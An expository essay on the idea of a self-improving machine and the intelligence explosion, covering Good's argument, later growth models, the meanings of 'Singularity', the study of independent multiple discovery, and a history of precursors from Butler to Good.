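# Reaching the idea of a self-improving machine independently, and learning that it is called the Singularity

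## The idea of a self-improving machine and its names

Designing machines takes intelligence. If people one day build a machine that is better at designing machines than they are, it could design a better machine than they could, and that machine could design a better one still. After enough rounds, the newest machine would be far more intelligent than the people who built the first. Many people have worked this out for themselves and learned only later that others had written about the idea and called it the Singularity.

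The idea is that an improved machine does the next round of improving. This step, called the loop here, distinguishes the idea from the ordinary expectation that machines will keep getting better. Car makers improve their cars every year, but the new car is no better than the old one at designing cars, whereas an improved designing machine is better at designing the next machine.

### Good's argument

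The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea the form that later writers quote. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the machines that came after them. By the term he meant a machine that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities; most people would now say superintelligence. The reasoning fills only a few lines. Set out in steps, with a fourth step that Good needed but left unsaid, it goes like this:

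1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is one of the intellectual activities in which it surpasses people.
3. So it can design better machines than people can, including one better than itself.
4. Each improvement makes the next one at least as easy.
5. Therefore machine intelligence will rise rapidly and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good called this rise an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would "unquestionably" follow. He also thought someone would more likely than not build the first such machine in the twentieth century, but no one did.

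The claim in step 3 that the machine can design something "better than itself" needs some support. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reasoned that a machine more intelligent than people can design something better than the best machine people can design. If people designed this machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. This argument covers the first round of improvement. Later rounds need step 4, which is the subject of most of the later dispute.

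"Easy" here has to mean easy for the machine doing the work. The problems themselves may get harder, as long as each machine's ability grows enough to make up for it. Chalmers called his version of this premise the proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, assuming such a number means something, the newest machine after 49 generations is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the first designer. Chalmers's own example of how the thesis might fail has gains of 10 percent, 5 percent, 2.5 percent and so on. In that case each machine still improves on the last, but none ever gets more than about 21 percent beyond the starting point, so there is no explosion.

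Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, but he still found the thesis plausible. He pointed out that fairly small differences in ability among people seem to make a large difference to what they design. Turing gave the world the computer, for example, while the average person designs nothing of importance. This shows that ability matters to design, but not that each further increase in ability helps as much as the one before, which step 4 requires. Chalmers made a stronger point when he noted that the thesis need not hold forever, since a hundred or so sizeable steps might be enough for superintelligence.

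Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treated step 4 as a question about returns on investment. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) begins with a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows if each neutron leads to more than one new neutron on average and dies away if it leads to fewer. Similarly, a machine that uses its intelligence to improve its intelligence may get back less than it put in, about as much, or more. Many computing problems demand exponentially more work for each equal step of progress, and if self-improvement is like that, it soon fizzles out. But the world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades by reinvesting what it produces, and perhaps AI will simply join in and speed up that growth. Yudkowsky leans towards the explosion, partly because the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times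 as long as the step before it, so gains in intelligence did not become exponentially harder. He concedes that this summary of human evolution is "incredibly oversimplified".

More recent work borrows its equations from the economics of growth. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out a common version, in which AI systems do all the research on making AI more efficient:

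$$\dot{A} = \delta C^{\lambda} A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

$A$ is the efficiency of the AI systems, $\dot{A}$ is the rate at which it rises, $C$ is the computing power they run on, and $\delta$ is the productivity of each researcher. $\lambda$ is at most 1, and is lower the more that researchers working at the same time get in each other's way. $\beta$ is higher the faster new ideas become hard to find. With $C$ fixed, efficiency grows faster than exponentially if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, and more slowly than exponentially if $\lambda$ is smaller.

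So research may get harder at every step and the explosion can still happen, if the extra machine labour outweighs the extra difficulty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) similarly concludes that when each improvement takes more research effort than the last, an explosion follows if and only if a measure of the returns to research is above one. Whether that measure is above one is a much more exact question than the one Good left. But Ord points out that $A$ measures how much work the machines get out of their hardware. Strictly speaking, the equation describes an explosion of labour, and a model of exploding *intelligence* is still missing.

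### The arithmetic of shrinking generations

How rapidly the machines improve depends on how long each generation takes, meaning the time one machine needs to produce the next. If the first generation takes 24 months and each later one takes half as long as the last, the times are 24, 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and their sum approaches 48 months without passing it. For any fixed ratio below one, the limit is the first time divided by one minus the ratio, which for halving is 24 ÷ 0.5 = 48 months. If each generation takes nine tenths as long as the last, the limit is 24 ÷ 0.1 = 240 months, or twenty years. If each takes as long as the last, or longer, the total has no limit.

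| Length of each generation | Months for 5 generations | Months for 10 | Months for 20 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the last | 46.5 | 47.95 | just under 48 | 48 |
| Nine tenths of the last | 98.3 | 156.3 | 210.8 | 240 |
| 24 months divided by the generation's number (24, 12, 8, 6 …) | 54.8 | 70.3 | 86.3 | none |
| Same as the last | 120 | 240 | 480 | none |

The third row, which follows a case from Ord, is the surprising one. Its generations shrink towards zero length, and the first twenty take far less time than those in the row above, yet the total time eventually exceeds any limit. The total stays finite only if the generations shrink quickly enough.

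The halving case goes back to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined machines doing the work that doubles computing speed. Each doubling makes the machines themselves twice as fast, so the next one takes half the time. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and stresses that it is logically independent of an intelligence explosion. With the earlier numbers, if the time per generation halves and the gains also halve, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, infinitely many generations fit into 48 months, but the machines end up only about 21 percent more intelligent than their first designer. If each generation instead gains 10 percent and takes 24 months, the machines become a hundred times as intelligent, but only after 98 years. Ord proves that when a process moves in separate generations, ability goes to infinity at a definite date only if the times add up to a finite total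 and the gains add up to an infinite one, so larger gains cannot make up for generations that shrink too slowly.

The 48-month limit holds only in the model, because each real machine would need some minimum time to design, build and test, so no series of them could get through infinitely many generations in four years. Ord notes that a program can rewrite the software around an AI model in seconds, but training a better model takes months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. If the minimum were one month, the halving series would reach it after the fifth generation and then continue at one generation a month, with no final date. The halving is not guaranteed either. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that larger gains in one generation do not necessarily shorten the next, and checking that each new system works may require more resources.

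An intelligence explosion could still happen without infinite growth. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects ability to become literally infinite, and thinks it more likely that growth would speed up, settle at a fast exponential rate and finally level off. The significance of this growth would depend on where it levelled off. Chalmers thought it unlikely that human thinking comes anywhere near the limits that physics allows. If he is right, ability could grow far beyond the human level before reaching those limits.

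### One word, several ideas

In recursive self-improvement, a system improves its own ability to make further improvements, or builds a successor that can. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Yudkowsky with establishing the term and with the condition that the ability to improve must itself grow, so getting better at some task is not enough. This process is supposed to lead to an intelligence explosion, but someone can easily believe in recursive self-improvement and expect little more from it than somewhat faster progress. Ord applies the term even to cases where people still do nearly all the work, or where the gains soon run out. In that broad sense, recursive self-improvement has already begun, since AI systems have found faster ways of multiplying matrices and helped to write the code of new AI systems.

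"The Singularity" is harder to define. In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky sorted the people who used the word into three schools and attributed to each a modest core claim and a strong one.

The intelligence explosion school is Good's, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that improves intelligence feeds back on itself. Its strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, and that the process surges to superintelligence before physical limits stop it. The core claim does not require the surge. According to the forum post *What are the differences between a singularity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but predicts a slow takeoff. The core claim also does not rule out predictions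 about what comes afterwards. Chalmers takes the explosion very seriously and reasons that if the first machines value scientific progress and build successors that value it too, one can expect a good deal of science in the world that follows.

The event horizon school, named after the boundary of a black hole that nobody outside can see past, holds that there is a limit to how far we can predict the future. Its advocate is the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge, whose *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point where "our models must be discarded". Yudkowsky explained the strong claim with chess: you can't know where the computer Deep Blue will move unless you play as well as it does, so nobody can foresee what a superhuman mind will do. This argument requires a superhuman mind but not a self-improving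 machine. Vinge's possible routes to such a mind included computer networks that "wake up" and biological improvements to the human brain, though he expected a loop of self-improvement to follow. Something like this limit can appear even without a superhuman mind. In a conversation that Stanislaw Ulam later described, the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of technology "approaching some essential singularity", beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. Vinge thought von Neumann was referring to normal progress rather than superhuman intelligence.

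The accelerating change school sees the Singularity as part of a long trend in which technology helps produce more technology, so progress speeds up. The strong version of the claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. The school's best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) traced the acceleration back to the beginnings of life and expected the twenty-first century to bring about twenty thousand years of progress at the 2001 rate. His account includes the self-improvement loop, in which scientists use their intelligence to become more intelligent, but the acceleration began long before them. Kurzweil also held that growth rates would stay finite and, in direct disagreement with Vinge, that people can already make "meaningful statements about the nature of life after the Singularity".

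One can accept a trend of this kind without expecting a singularity. Gordon Moore, after whom the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip is named, is a clear example. Stanford University's *The Naïveté of "Exponential" Growth* (2010) cites a 2008 article in which Moore judged a technological singularity unlikely ever to occur. Even very fast acceleration may not involve superhuman minds. The economist Robin Hanson modelled an economy of copied human brains running on computers and concluded that it would double in size within months, and Yudkowsky remarked that nobody in this model is smarter than any existing human.

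Yudkowsky thought that the three core claims support one another but that the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human machines to make a forecast for 2099. The strong event horizon claim implies that no such forecast is possible, while the strong explosion claim implies that progress would be much faster than forecast, because the designers would no longer be thinking at human speed. Yudkowsky thought the word "singularity" belonged to Vinge's school, because Vinge's meaning was the original one. Three years later, Chalmers called Good's explosion perhaps the core sense of the term and used "singularity" for that alone.

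## What counts as reaching an idea independently

People who work out the loop for themselves and later come across Good's paper have had an experience common in science. The sociologist Robert Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that scientists had made similar discoveries separately in thousands of cases, sometimes almost at the same moment and sometimes many years apart. This is called multiple discovery, and people have repeatedly noticed it afresh too. Merton named about twenty who had pointed it out over the previous century or so, including Friedrich Engels and Albert Einstein.

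The meaning of "separately" is less clear. Two people who have never heard of each other may have read the same book. Or someone may have read the idea, forgotten it, and later mistaken the memory for a new thought.

### Discoveries made more than once

*Are Inventions Inevitable?*, a 1922 paper by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists about 150 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently. Newton and Leibniz both invented the calculus, for example, and Scheele and Priestley both discovered oxygen. They concluded that an invention is more or less inevitable once its ingredients exist. Once people had boats and steam engines, somebody was going to build a steamboat, because every generation has enough able people to do it. *Social Change*, a 1924 critique of Ogburn's theory, sums up this view by calling the existing culture the "mother of invention".

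Such a list grows when its compilers describe inventions loosely, since "the steamboat" covers many boats that worked in different ways. It also leaves out people who worked on the same problems without solving them, and Merton pointed out that we usually don't know how many there were. So discoveries may be inevitable only under certain conditions, and nobody has worked out exactly what those are.

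Merton nevertheless went further than Ogburn and Thomas in a 1961 paper, *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery*. He thought that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", and that singletons, the discoveries made only once, need special explanation, although people tend to treat repeated discoveries as the curiosity. The blog post *Classics in Historiography of Science*, which quotes this passage, gives Merton's example of Henry Cavendish, many of whose discoveries remained unknown after his death until other people made them again. On this view, a singleton is usually a discovery that others would have made if somebody had not published it first. As the historian John Hedley Brooke describes the argument, scientists' concern for priority is a sign that others were close behind. That concern seems decent evidence that scientists expect rivals, but weaker evidence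 that the rivals would have succeeded. Merton's claim is also hard to test, because once a discovery is widely known, hardly anyone can still make it independently.

Merton and a colleague, Elinor Barber, studied 264 multiples closely, and the 1961 paper gives the number of discoverers for each. If every discovery were equally easy to repeat and no discoverer affected another, these numbers should roughly follow a Poisson distribution, as does the number of raindrops that land on each paving stone. The last column below shows a Poisson distribution fitted to Merton's cases.

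| Number of discoverers | Merton's count | Poisson prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 156 |
| 3 | 51 | 73 |
| 4 | 17 | 26 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 2 |

Too many discoveries have six or more discoverers to fit Merton's mathematical model. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found this long tail in Merton's cases, in a larger collection of 1,434 multiples and in records of protein structures. They concluded that the model was wrong but that Merton's core claim was right, and discoveries come from their historical context rather than from isolated genius. The tail may exist because some discoveries are much easier than others, or because many of the discoverers had learned from one another or from the same source, and we can't tell which by counting discoverers.

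Li and colleagues also tried to find multiples automatically, among 12,564 highly cited papers. They used the disruption index, which is high when later papers cite a paper without also citing the work it built on, and grouped together papers that had displaced the same earlier one. *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* (2026) rejects this approach on the grounds that citation patterns cannot reveal breakthroughs. Even if they could, they would not show whether the breakthroughs were made independently. Li and colleagues cite, for example, the double helix, proposed by Watson and Crick and, "independently", by Franklin and Gosling. But before Watson and Crick finished their model, Watson had seen an X-ray photograph from Franklin's work and Crick had read a report of her unpublished measurements.

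### Reading an idea back into old books

The opposite mistake is to find the idea everywhere. In the 1968 edition of *Social Theory and Social Structure*, Merton warned against what he called adumbrationism. Once somebody has stated an idea clearly, scholars search older books for anything that resembles it and read the clear idea back into vague remarks. Merton liked the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's line that everything of importance "has been said before by somebody who did not discover it". An earlier statement counts as the same idea only if its author had the parts that make the idea work and saw at least some of what follows from them.

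An old prediction that machines will one day surpass us is only a precursor, an earlier statement of part of the idea, unless its author also saw that a machine could improve itself repeatedly, each improvement helping it make the next. A reader who knows Good's argument can easily mistake a precursor like this for a forecast of the intelligence explosion.

### Darwin, Wallace and Matthew

Natural selection is probably the best-known multiple discovery, though it is a less clear-cut example than people usually assume. The theory holds that living things vary and more are born than can survive, so those with variations that suit their surroundings tend to survive and pass those variations on, which produces new species over long periods.

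Charles Darwin reached the theory of natural selection in 1838 and spent twenty years gathering evidence without publishing. In February 1858 Alfred Russel Wallace, a naturalist collecting specimens in what is now Indonesia, worked out much the same theory during a bout of fever, wrote it down and posted it to Darwin. In letters that Merton quotes, Darwin complained to the geologist Charles Lyell that it "seems hard" to lose "my priority of many years' standing" and, a few days later, told the botanist Joseph Hooker that it was "miserable in me to care at all about priority". Lyell and Hooker had both men's work read to the Linnean Society in London on 1 July.

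We can be confident that Darwin did not take the theory of natural selection from Wallace, because he had written a long essay on it in 1844, which Hooker had read, and had outlined it in a letter to the American botanist Asa Gray in 1857. Without these dated records, we would have only Darwin's word that he had the idea before reading Wallace's manuscript.

Wallace didn't take the theory from Darwin either. The two had corresponded, and Wallace knew that Darwin was working on the origin of species, but Darwin had not explained in his letters how he thought species changed. But both men had read Thomas Malthus's *Essay on the Principle of Population*, which argues that an unchecked human population will outgrow its food supply, and both credited it with the decisive hint.

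Malthus's *Essay* was a common source, meaning something that several people have all read or seen and that may explain why they reached the same idea. It supplied the struggle to survive but not the conclusion that this struggle would turn one species into another, and most of its many readers never drew that conclusion. So Darwin and Wallace were independent of each other but not of Malthus. Both deserve credit for the theory, but we learn less from their case than it first appears about how likely two unconnected people are to think of natural selection.

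Patrick Matthew, a Scottish landowner and fruit grower, described natural selection before Darwin or Wallace. His 1831 book *On Naval Timber and Arboriculture*, which is mostly about growing trees for warships, sets out the theory in scattered passages, many of them in an appendix. Matthew was more than a precursor, since he described variation, overproduction and survival of the best suited, and thought that new species could result. Few people noticed until 1860, when Matthew read a review of *On the Origin of Species* and wrote to a gardening magazine to say that he had already published the theory. Darwin replied in the same magazine that Matthew had anticipated it by many years. Merton describes such cases as a signal that gets lost in the noise of everything else scientists publish, so that somebody has to send it again.

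Matthew also wrote that the theory had come to him as "a self-evident fact" and had not seemed like a discovery. This may be part of why he put it in a book about timber. People who find an idea obvious have little reason to write it down carefully, and they may leave no record of it.

### Forgotten memories

Nobody can prove that they have never met an idea before. In cryptomnesia, a person mistakes a forgotten memory for a new thought, and the two feel the same. Merton preferred this word to "unconscious plagiary", which makes an ordinary failure of memory sound like an offence.

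One of his examples is minor, which makes it easier to believe. In a 1956 textbook, the statistician W. Allen Wallis and a co-author numbered each table by the page it was on, so that readers could find it easily. An economist wrote to say that a handbook from 1932 had done the same. Wallis replied that the handbook was almost certainly in his office, among books a predecessor had left behind. He could not recall ever looking inside it, but thought he might have done so, noticed the numbering, forgotten it and later "thought it up" again. There was no way to find out whether he had.

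The same doubt applies to bigger ideas. Sigmund Freud was given the works of the writer Ludwig Börne at fourteen and still owned them fifty years later. One of the essays recommends a way of writing that is close to free association, the central method of psychoanalysis, but Freud could not remember having read it. People can even forget their own ideas. Otto Loewi woke one night with a plan for the experiment that proved nerves pass on their signals chemically, a discovery for which he later won a Nobel Prize. Years afterwards, a former student reminded him that he had reported the basic idea eighteen years before that night.

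We can't learn from anecdotes like these how often it happens. In 1989 the psychologists Alan Brown and Dana Murphy published the first experiments on the question. In one version, people sat in groups of four and took turns naming members of a category, such as musical instruments, without repeating an earlier answer. Afterwards each person had to list their own items and then add an equal number that nobody in the group had mentioned. Despite these instructions, between about 3 and 9 percent of their responses, depending on the task, were ones that somebody else had already given. The most likely source was the person who had spoken just before them, perhaps because they had been busy preparing their own answer at the time.

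These rates do not carry over directly to an idea like the loop. The participants recalled single words after a few minutes, whereas a claim of independent discovery usually concerns an argument and a gap of years. An argument is harder to absorb without noticing than a single word. But the loop is an unusually short argument that fits into one sentence of a novel or magazine article, and a reader could easily remember it but forget where it came from.

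### Four questions

Independent arrival, as the term is used here, means working out the loop without having read it or been told it. These cases suggest four questions to put to anyone who claims to have done this:

1. Did the person have the loop, or only a precursor?
2. Is there a dated record from before they met the name?
3. What had they read or watched?
4. Who reports it, and how long afterwards?

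If the person had only a precursor of the idea, the other questions hardly matter, because there is no independent discovery to date or explain. Memory is also least reliable about whether someone had the full idea or only a precursor. Someone who thought as a child that computers would one day outsmart us, and has since read Good and Vinge, may sincerely remember having worked out the whole argument back then.

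A diary entry, a school essay or an old email can settle whether someone reached the idea independently, provided it contains the argument and dates from before the person came across the idea under its name. Most people have no such record. Since few people write down their passing thoughts, the lack of a record does not show that the claim is false, but the claim then rests on memory.

People can rarely say exactly what they had read or watched before they had the idea, and "nothing" is not a believable answer. It is more useful to ask what each source supplied. If a source described the loop of a machine improving itself and the person took it in, they did not reach the idea independently, even if they have forgotten the source. If it supplied a premise, as Malthus did for Darwin and Wallace, the reader still had to work out the last step. If it supplied only the subject, it explains why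 they were thinking about intelligent machines but not what they concluded.

The claim that someone reached an idea independently nearly always comes from that person. Darwin's autobiography, written 38 years after the event, dates his reading of Malthus to October 1838, but his notebook has an entry on it dated 28 September. That error is harmless, but Loewi's was not, and Freud remarked that feeling sure of a memory "has no objective value". People also have an interest in being first. Of the 36 multiple discoveries from before 1700 that Merton and Barber studied, 92 percent led to strenuous fights over priority, though the figure fell to 33 percent for the first half of the twentieth century. Someone who thought of a self-improving machine decades after Good published the idea can't claim priority, but they may still take pride in having thought of it as a child.

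Real accounts of finding the idea vary a good deal on all four points. Even if many people reached it independently, that might not make it more likely to be true, since, as Merton noted, people have sometimes reached errors independently too.

### A teenager and a programmer

Suppose a sixteen-year-old in 1996 has seen several films about computers that turn on their makers, including *Terminator 2*, in which a military computer "begins to learn at a geometric rate" and soon tries to wipe out humanity. That spring the teenager writes in a dated notebook that a computer clever enough to design computers would design a cleverer one, which would design another cleverer than itself, and that people would soon be unable to keep up. Three years later the teenager reads Vinge's essay and recognises the idea. In 2012 they tell the story online.

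The notebook describes the loop and dates from three years before the teenager learned the name. The films, which millions of other people also saw, supplied powerful computers, rapid progress and a bad ending. But *Terminator 2* did not supply the loop, because learning fast is different from designing a better learner. The online story came sixteen years after the notebook, but the delay matters little here because the story can be checked against the notebook. The teenager may have seen the argument in a magazine and forgotten it. Still, the teenager seems to have reached the idea independently, after the films had pointed in the right direction. If the notebook had contained only the prediction that computers would take over one day, it would have shown a precursor shared by millions of other viewers. Without the notebook, there would be only a memory from 1996, retold by someone who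 had since read Vinge, and it would be hard to tell how much of it came from Vinge's essay.

Suppose a programmer writes a compiler in 1988, a program that translates human-written code into instructions a machine can run. The compiler is written in the language it translates, so it can compile its own code. In 2015 the programmer reads about recursive self-improvement and says, "I built that in 1988." The programmer has dated backups of every version, and had read compiler textbooks but no science fiction and nothing about AI.

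This case is much stronger than the teenager's on records and reading, but it probably fails on the loop. Suppose the compiler takes ten minutes to compile itself, and the programmer thinks of a way to make it produce code that runs twice as fast. The old version compiles the improved source code in ten minutes. The result produces fast code but still runs slowly, because the old version compiled it. The programmer then has it compile its own source code, which takes another ten minutes and produces a compiler that also runs fast. This one compiles itself in five minutes, and the output is an exact copy. Repeating this last step doesn't make the compiler any faster, because it can apply an improvement to itself, but the programmer has to come up with each new one.

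The backups prove that the programmer had a self-compiling compiler in 1988, which nobody disputes. Much better evidence would be a note from that year in which the programmer asked what would happen if the compiler could think of its own improvements and each one made it better at thinking of the next.

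## Published versions of the idea from 1863 to 1985

Histories of the idea usually begin with "Darwin among the Machines", a letter by Samuel Butler that *The Press* of Christchurch published on 13 June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species* came out. Butler, an English sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a well-known novelist, described machines as an evolving kind of life, predicted that in time "we shall find ourselves the inferior race", and called on people to destroy every machine. According to Slashdot's *161 Years Ago, a New Zealand Sheep Farmer Predicted AI Doom*, this may be the first published argument for stopping technology to keep machines from dominating us.

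Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, put Butler first in a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of AI. But Butler did not describe a machine that improves itself. In his letter, people improve the machines, "daily giving them greater power". His novel *Erewhon* (1872) adds that machines already help to make other machines, though people still design them.

*Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, a chapter from a history of self-reproducing machines, describes Laurence Manning's later story "The Call of the Mech-Men" (1933), in which robots from another planet laugh at the human belief that people are the masters of their technology. On Earth the robots see "Machines evolving with humans doing all work!" Butler pictured machine evolution the same way, and it becomes a self-improvement loop only if the machines take over the work.

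### The loop in magazine fiction

S. Fowler Wright's "Automata", which the American magazine *Weird Tales* printed in 1929, follows technical progress into the far future, when machines no longer need people to service them, can reproduce, and design their own offspring. This is most of the self-improvement loop, provided that each generation is a better designer than the one before.

Three years later John W. Campbell described the missing step, in which a machine builds a better machine. His story *The Last Evolution* (Campbell, 1932) is set in 2538, when two million people live in idleness on what intelligent machines produce. Invaders from another star attack with a beam that kills every living thing it touches, and the existing machines are too weak to stop them. The machines pool the knowledge of centuries in a more powerful brain, F-1. After consulting a human scientist, whose leaps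 of intuition it cannot match, F-1 burns out its own generators building a smaller machine, F-2. F-2 decides that F-1 is not worth repairing because "my type is better", takes it apart, and starts to build more machines.

So a machine builds a better machine, which then builds the next one. But Campbell told this as a series of events and gave no general reason why it should happen or keep speeding up. F-2's first product is a machine for giving orders, and it isn't clear that that machine would be any better at designing. Campbell's story "The Machine" (1935) is more explicit. According to *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, the people of another planet build a thinking machine and tell it to make better versions of itself. The improved machine looks after them so well that they can no longer look after themselves, and it leaves the planet for their own good.

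It is not known whether Campbell had read Wright, but he cannot have taken the loop from a scientist, because none had yet published it. From 1937 he edited *Astounding Science Fiction*, perhaps the most influential magazine in the field. Other writers also used the loop. In Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), for example, military robots design new kinds of robot that are increasingly hard to tell from people. By the 1950s, anyone who read much science fiction could have come across the loop.

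### Machines that build more complicated machines

In a 1948 lecture, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that machines above a certain level of complication can build copies of themselves or even, in his words, "construct higher entities". Below that level, he said, a machine is more complicated than the things it makes, as in ordinary experience, so a series of machines that each built the next would get simpler.

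In his design, a machine reads a tape and builds whatever the tape describes from the parts around it. The machine includes a device that copies tapes, and its tape describes the whole machine, including the copier. The machine builds a second machine, copies the tape and puts the copy inside, so the second machine can do the same. Since a tape can describe any machine made from the available parts, it can also describe one more complicated than the builder.

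In lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949, von Neumann went further. He said that above a critical size the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself". Muehlhauser judges that this came very close to the intelligence explosion, and the wording certainly does. The main difference is that von Neumann's process has no designer. Each machine builds what its tape describes, so a better machine requires a better tape. He suggested that random changes to the tape would act like mutations, so that machines could evolve as living things do. In Good's argument, the machine's intelligence produces the improvement, and a more intelligent machine produces a larger one. Von Neumann described repeated, explosive improvement, but his machines did not have to be intelligent, so he counts here as a precursor,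 though he is a closer call than Butler.

In 1952 Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist who worked on mathematical models of nerve cells, came closer to the idea of a self-improving machine. He described von Neumann's self-copying machine, credited him with it, and added that such a machine could learn and therefore "make other machines better adapted to its environment". The improvement would come from what the machine had learned, so it would no longer require chance. But McCulloch didn't say that the better-adapted machine would be better at making machines. His version also can't be counted as a separate discovery, because he was explicitly adding to von Neumann's idea.

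In his 1956 paper "Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier", the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby asked whether a machine could be more intelligent than its designer. He compared intelligence to physical power. A crane driver can lift far more than his muscles could, because he only controls the power that the engine supplies. Ashby thought that solving a problem consists largely of selecting the right answer from a great many possible ones. If so, the designer need only state what counts as a right answer and build a device that tests possibilities until one passes, and the device can then find answers that the designer never could.

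This is a premise of the self-improvement loop, and it was disputed at the time because many people believed that a machine could never do more than its makers had put into it. But Ashby seems to have been content with one round of amplification. He did not pursue the possibility of using the amplifier to produce a better one.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem took up Ashby's amplifier, crediting him by name, in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long book of speculation about future technology. Lem wanted one because he thought scientific information was growing exponentially and would soon require more scientists than there were people, so machines would have to do some of the science. His amplifier seems closer to Ashby's than to Good's. He can hardly have influenced the British and American authors, because a full English translation did not appear until 2013.

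### Turing's talk and Good's drafts

Alan Turing gave his fullest account of machines overtaking people in a talk in Manchester in about 1951. He thought that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as Butler had described in *Erewhon*. The talk is a precursor because Turing's machines improve by learning and conversation, and none designs another. Its mention of Butler shows where Turing found at least part of the idea.

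I. J. Good had been Turing's statistician at Bletchley Park, where they broke German naval codes during the war. In the same year as Turing's talk, Good reviewed a book about computers by the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had kept an open mind on whether machines would ever "think for themselves". Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, thought that a machine would probably surpass people in intellect when it "could do its own programming". He added that "Turing and others" had given the question some attention.

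In both 1962 and 1965, Good cited this review as an early statement of the intelligence explosion. But it does not describe one, because he says what would make a machine superior to us and leaves out what that machine would do next. A reader who already knows the idea can easily supply the rest, since a machine that writes its own programs might write one that is better at writing programs. Merton warned historians against reading a later idea into an earlier text in this way, and Good seems to have done it with his own review.

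The self-improvement loop first appears in a lecture that Good gave for IBM on 17 December 1958 and published the following June. Most of *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959) is about artificial nerve cells, but the last page considers a machine good enough, "say at a cost of $100,000,000", to design an even better one. Good wrote that an "explosion" would clearly occur at that point, and that people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and no longer need to work. He thought the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

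An earlier passage in the lecture may show how Good reached the idea. He defined learning as changing a procedure, in light of experience, in a way that tends to improve it. The method for making those changes is itself a procedure, which he called type II, and a system can learn to improve that one too, "and so on". Such a system is already improving its means of improvement, although this happens within a single machine and does not obviously lead to runaway growth.

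In the lecture, Good also predicted a fast transition, more clearly than he did later. He thought a mechanical brain would be of little real use until it was near a "critical size", so there would be only a very short time between having no very good machines and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that a really useful artificial brain was 20 years away, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or between about 13 and 30 years.

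In 1962 Good edited *The Scientist Speculates*, a collection of half-formed ideas by scientists, and included one of his own, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). It described how people might build the first self-improving machine. They would start with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense they could probably build one with that of a human baby, and for a little more, that of the baby Newton. They would then educate it, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical machine. Science would then develop explosively, far faster than it ever had. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978.

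Good also considered how an intelligence explosion might fail. A selfish machine might not design its own replacement, but people could let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, in which case the best hope of an explosion would be specially bred human geniuses, who might find a way through it. Good thought a ceiling was unlikely. One of his associate editors was less confident and added a note arguing that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to solve them. The editor's example was psychical research. The argument is an early form of the objection that research gets harder as it goes on.

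Good's famous 1965 paper was therefore at least the third version of the argument. He finished the first draft in April 1963 and amended it in May 1964. He added the definition of an ultraintelligent machine, the full phrase "intelligence explosion", and the compact reasoning that later writers quote. In discussing the explosion, he cited only his own work: the review, the IBM lecture and the 1962 essay.

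### How much Good owed to Turing

Good's citations give the misleading impression that he had no predecessors. Donald Michie, who worked with Good and Turing at Bletchley Park, later recalled that the three of them had formed a sort of discussion club around Turing's idea of a "child machine". Instead of programming an adult mind, people would build a simple one that could learn, and then teach it. Good's baby Newton is a child machine, and in 1965 he was still writing that teaching the machine would be like teaching a child. The 1962 essay begins with Turing's "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which proposes the child machine in print.

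That article may also have supplied the image of an explosion. Turing compared a mind to an atomic pile. In most minds, as in a pile below the critical size, an idea from outside sets off a few others and then dies away. In a few minds one idea leads to more and more, and Turing asked whether a machine could be "super-critical" in the same way. Nine years later Good wrote about an explosion and a "critical size". But von Neumann had used both terms in 1949, in lectures that remained unpublished until 1966. The atomic bomb could well be the common source, since this sort of comparison must have occurred to many people in the years after Hiroshima.

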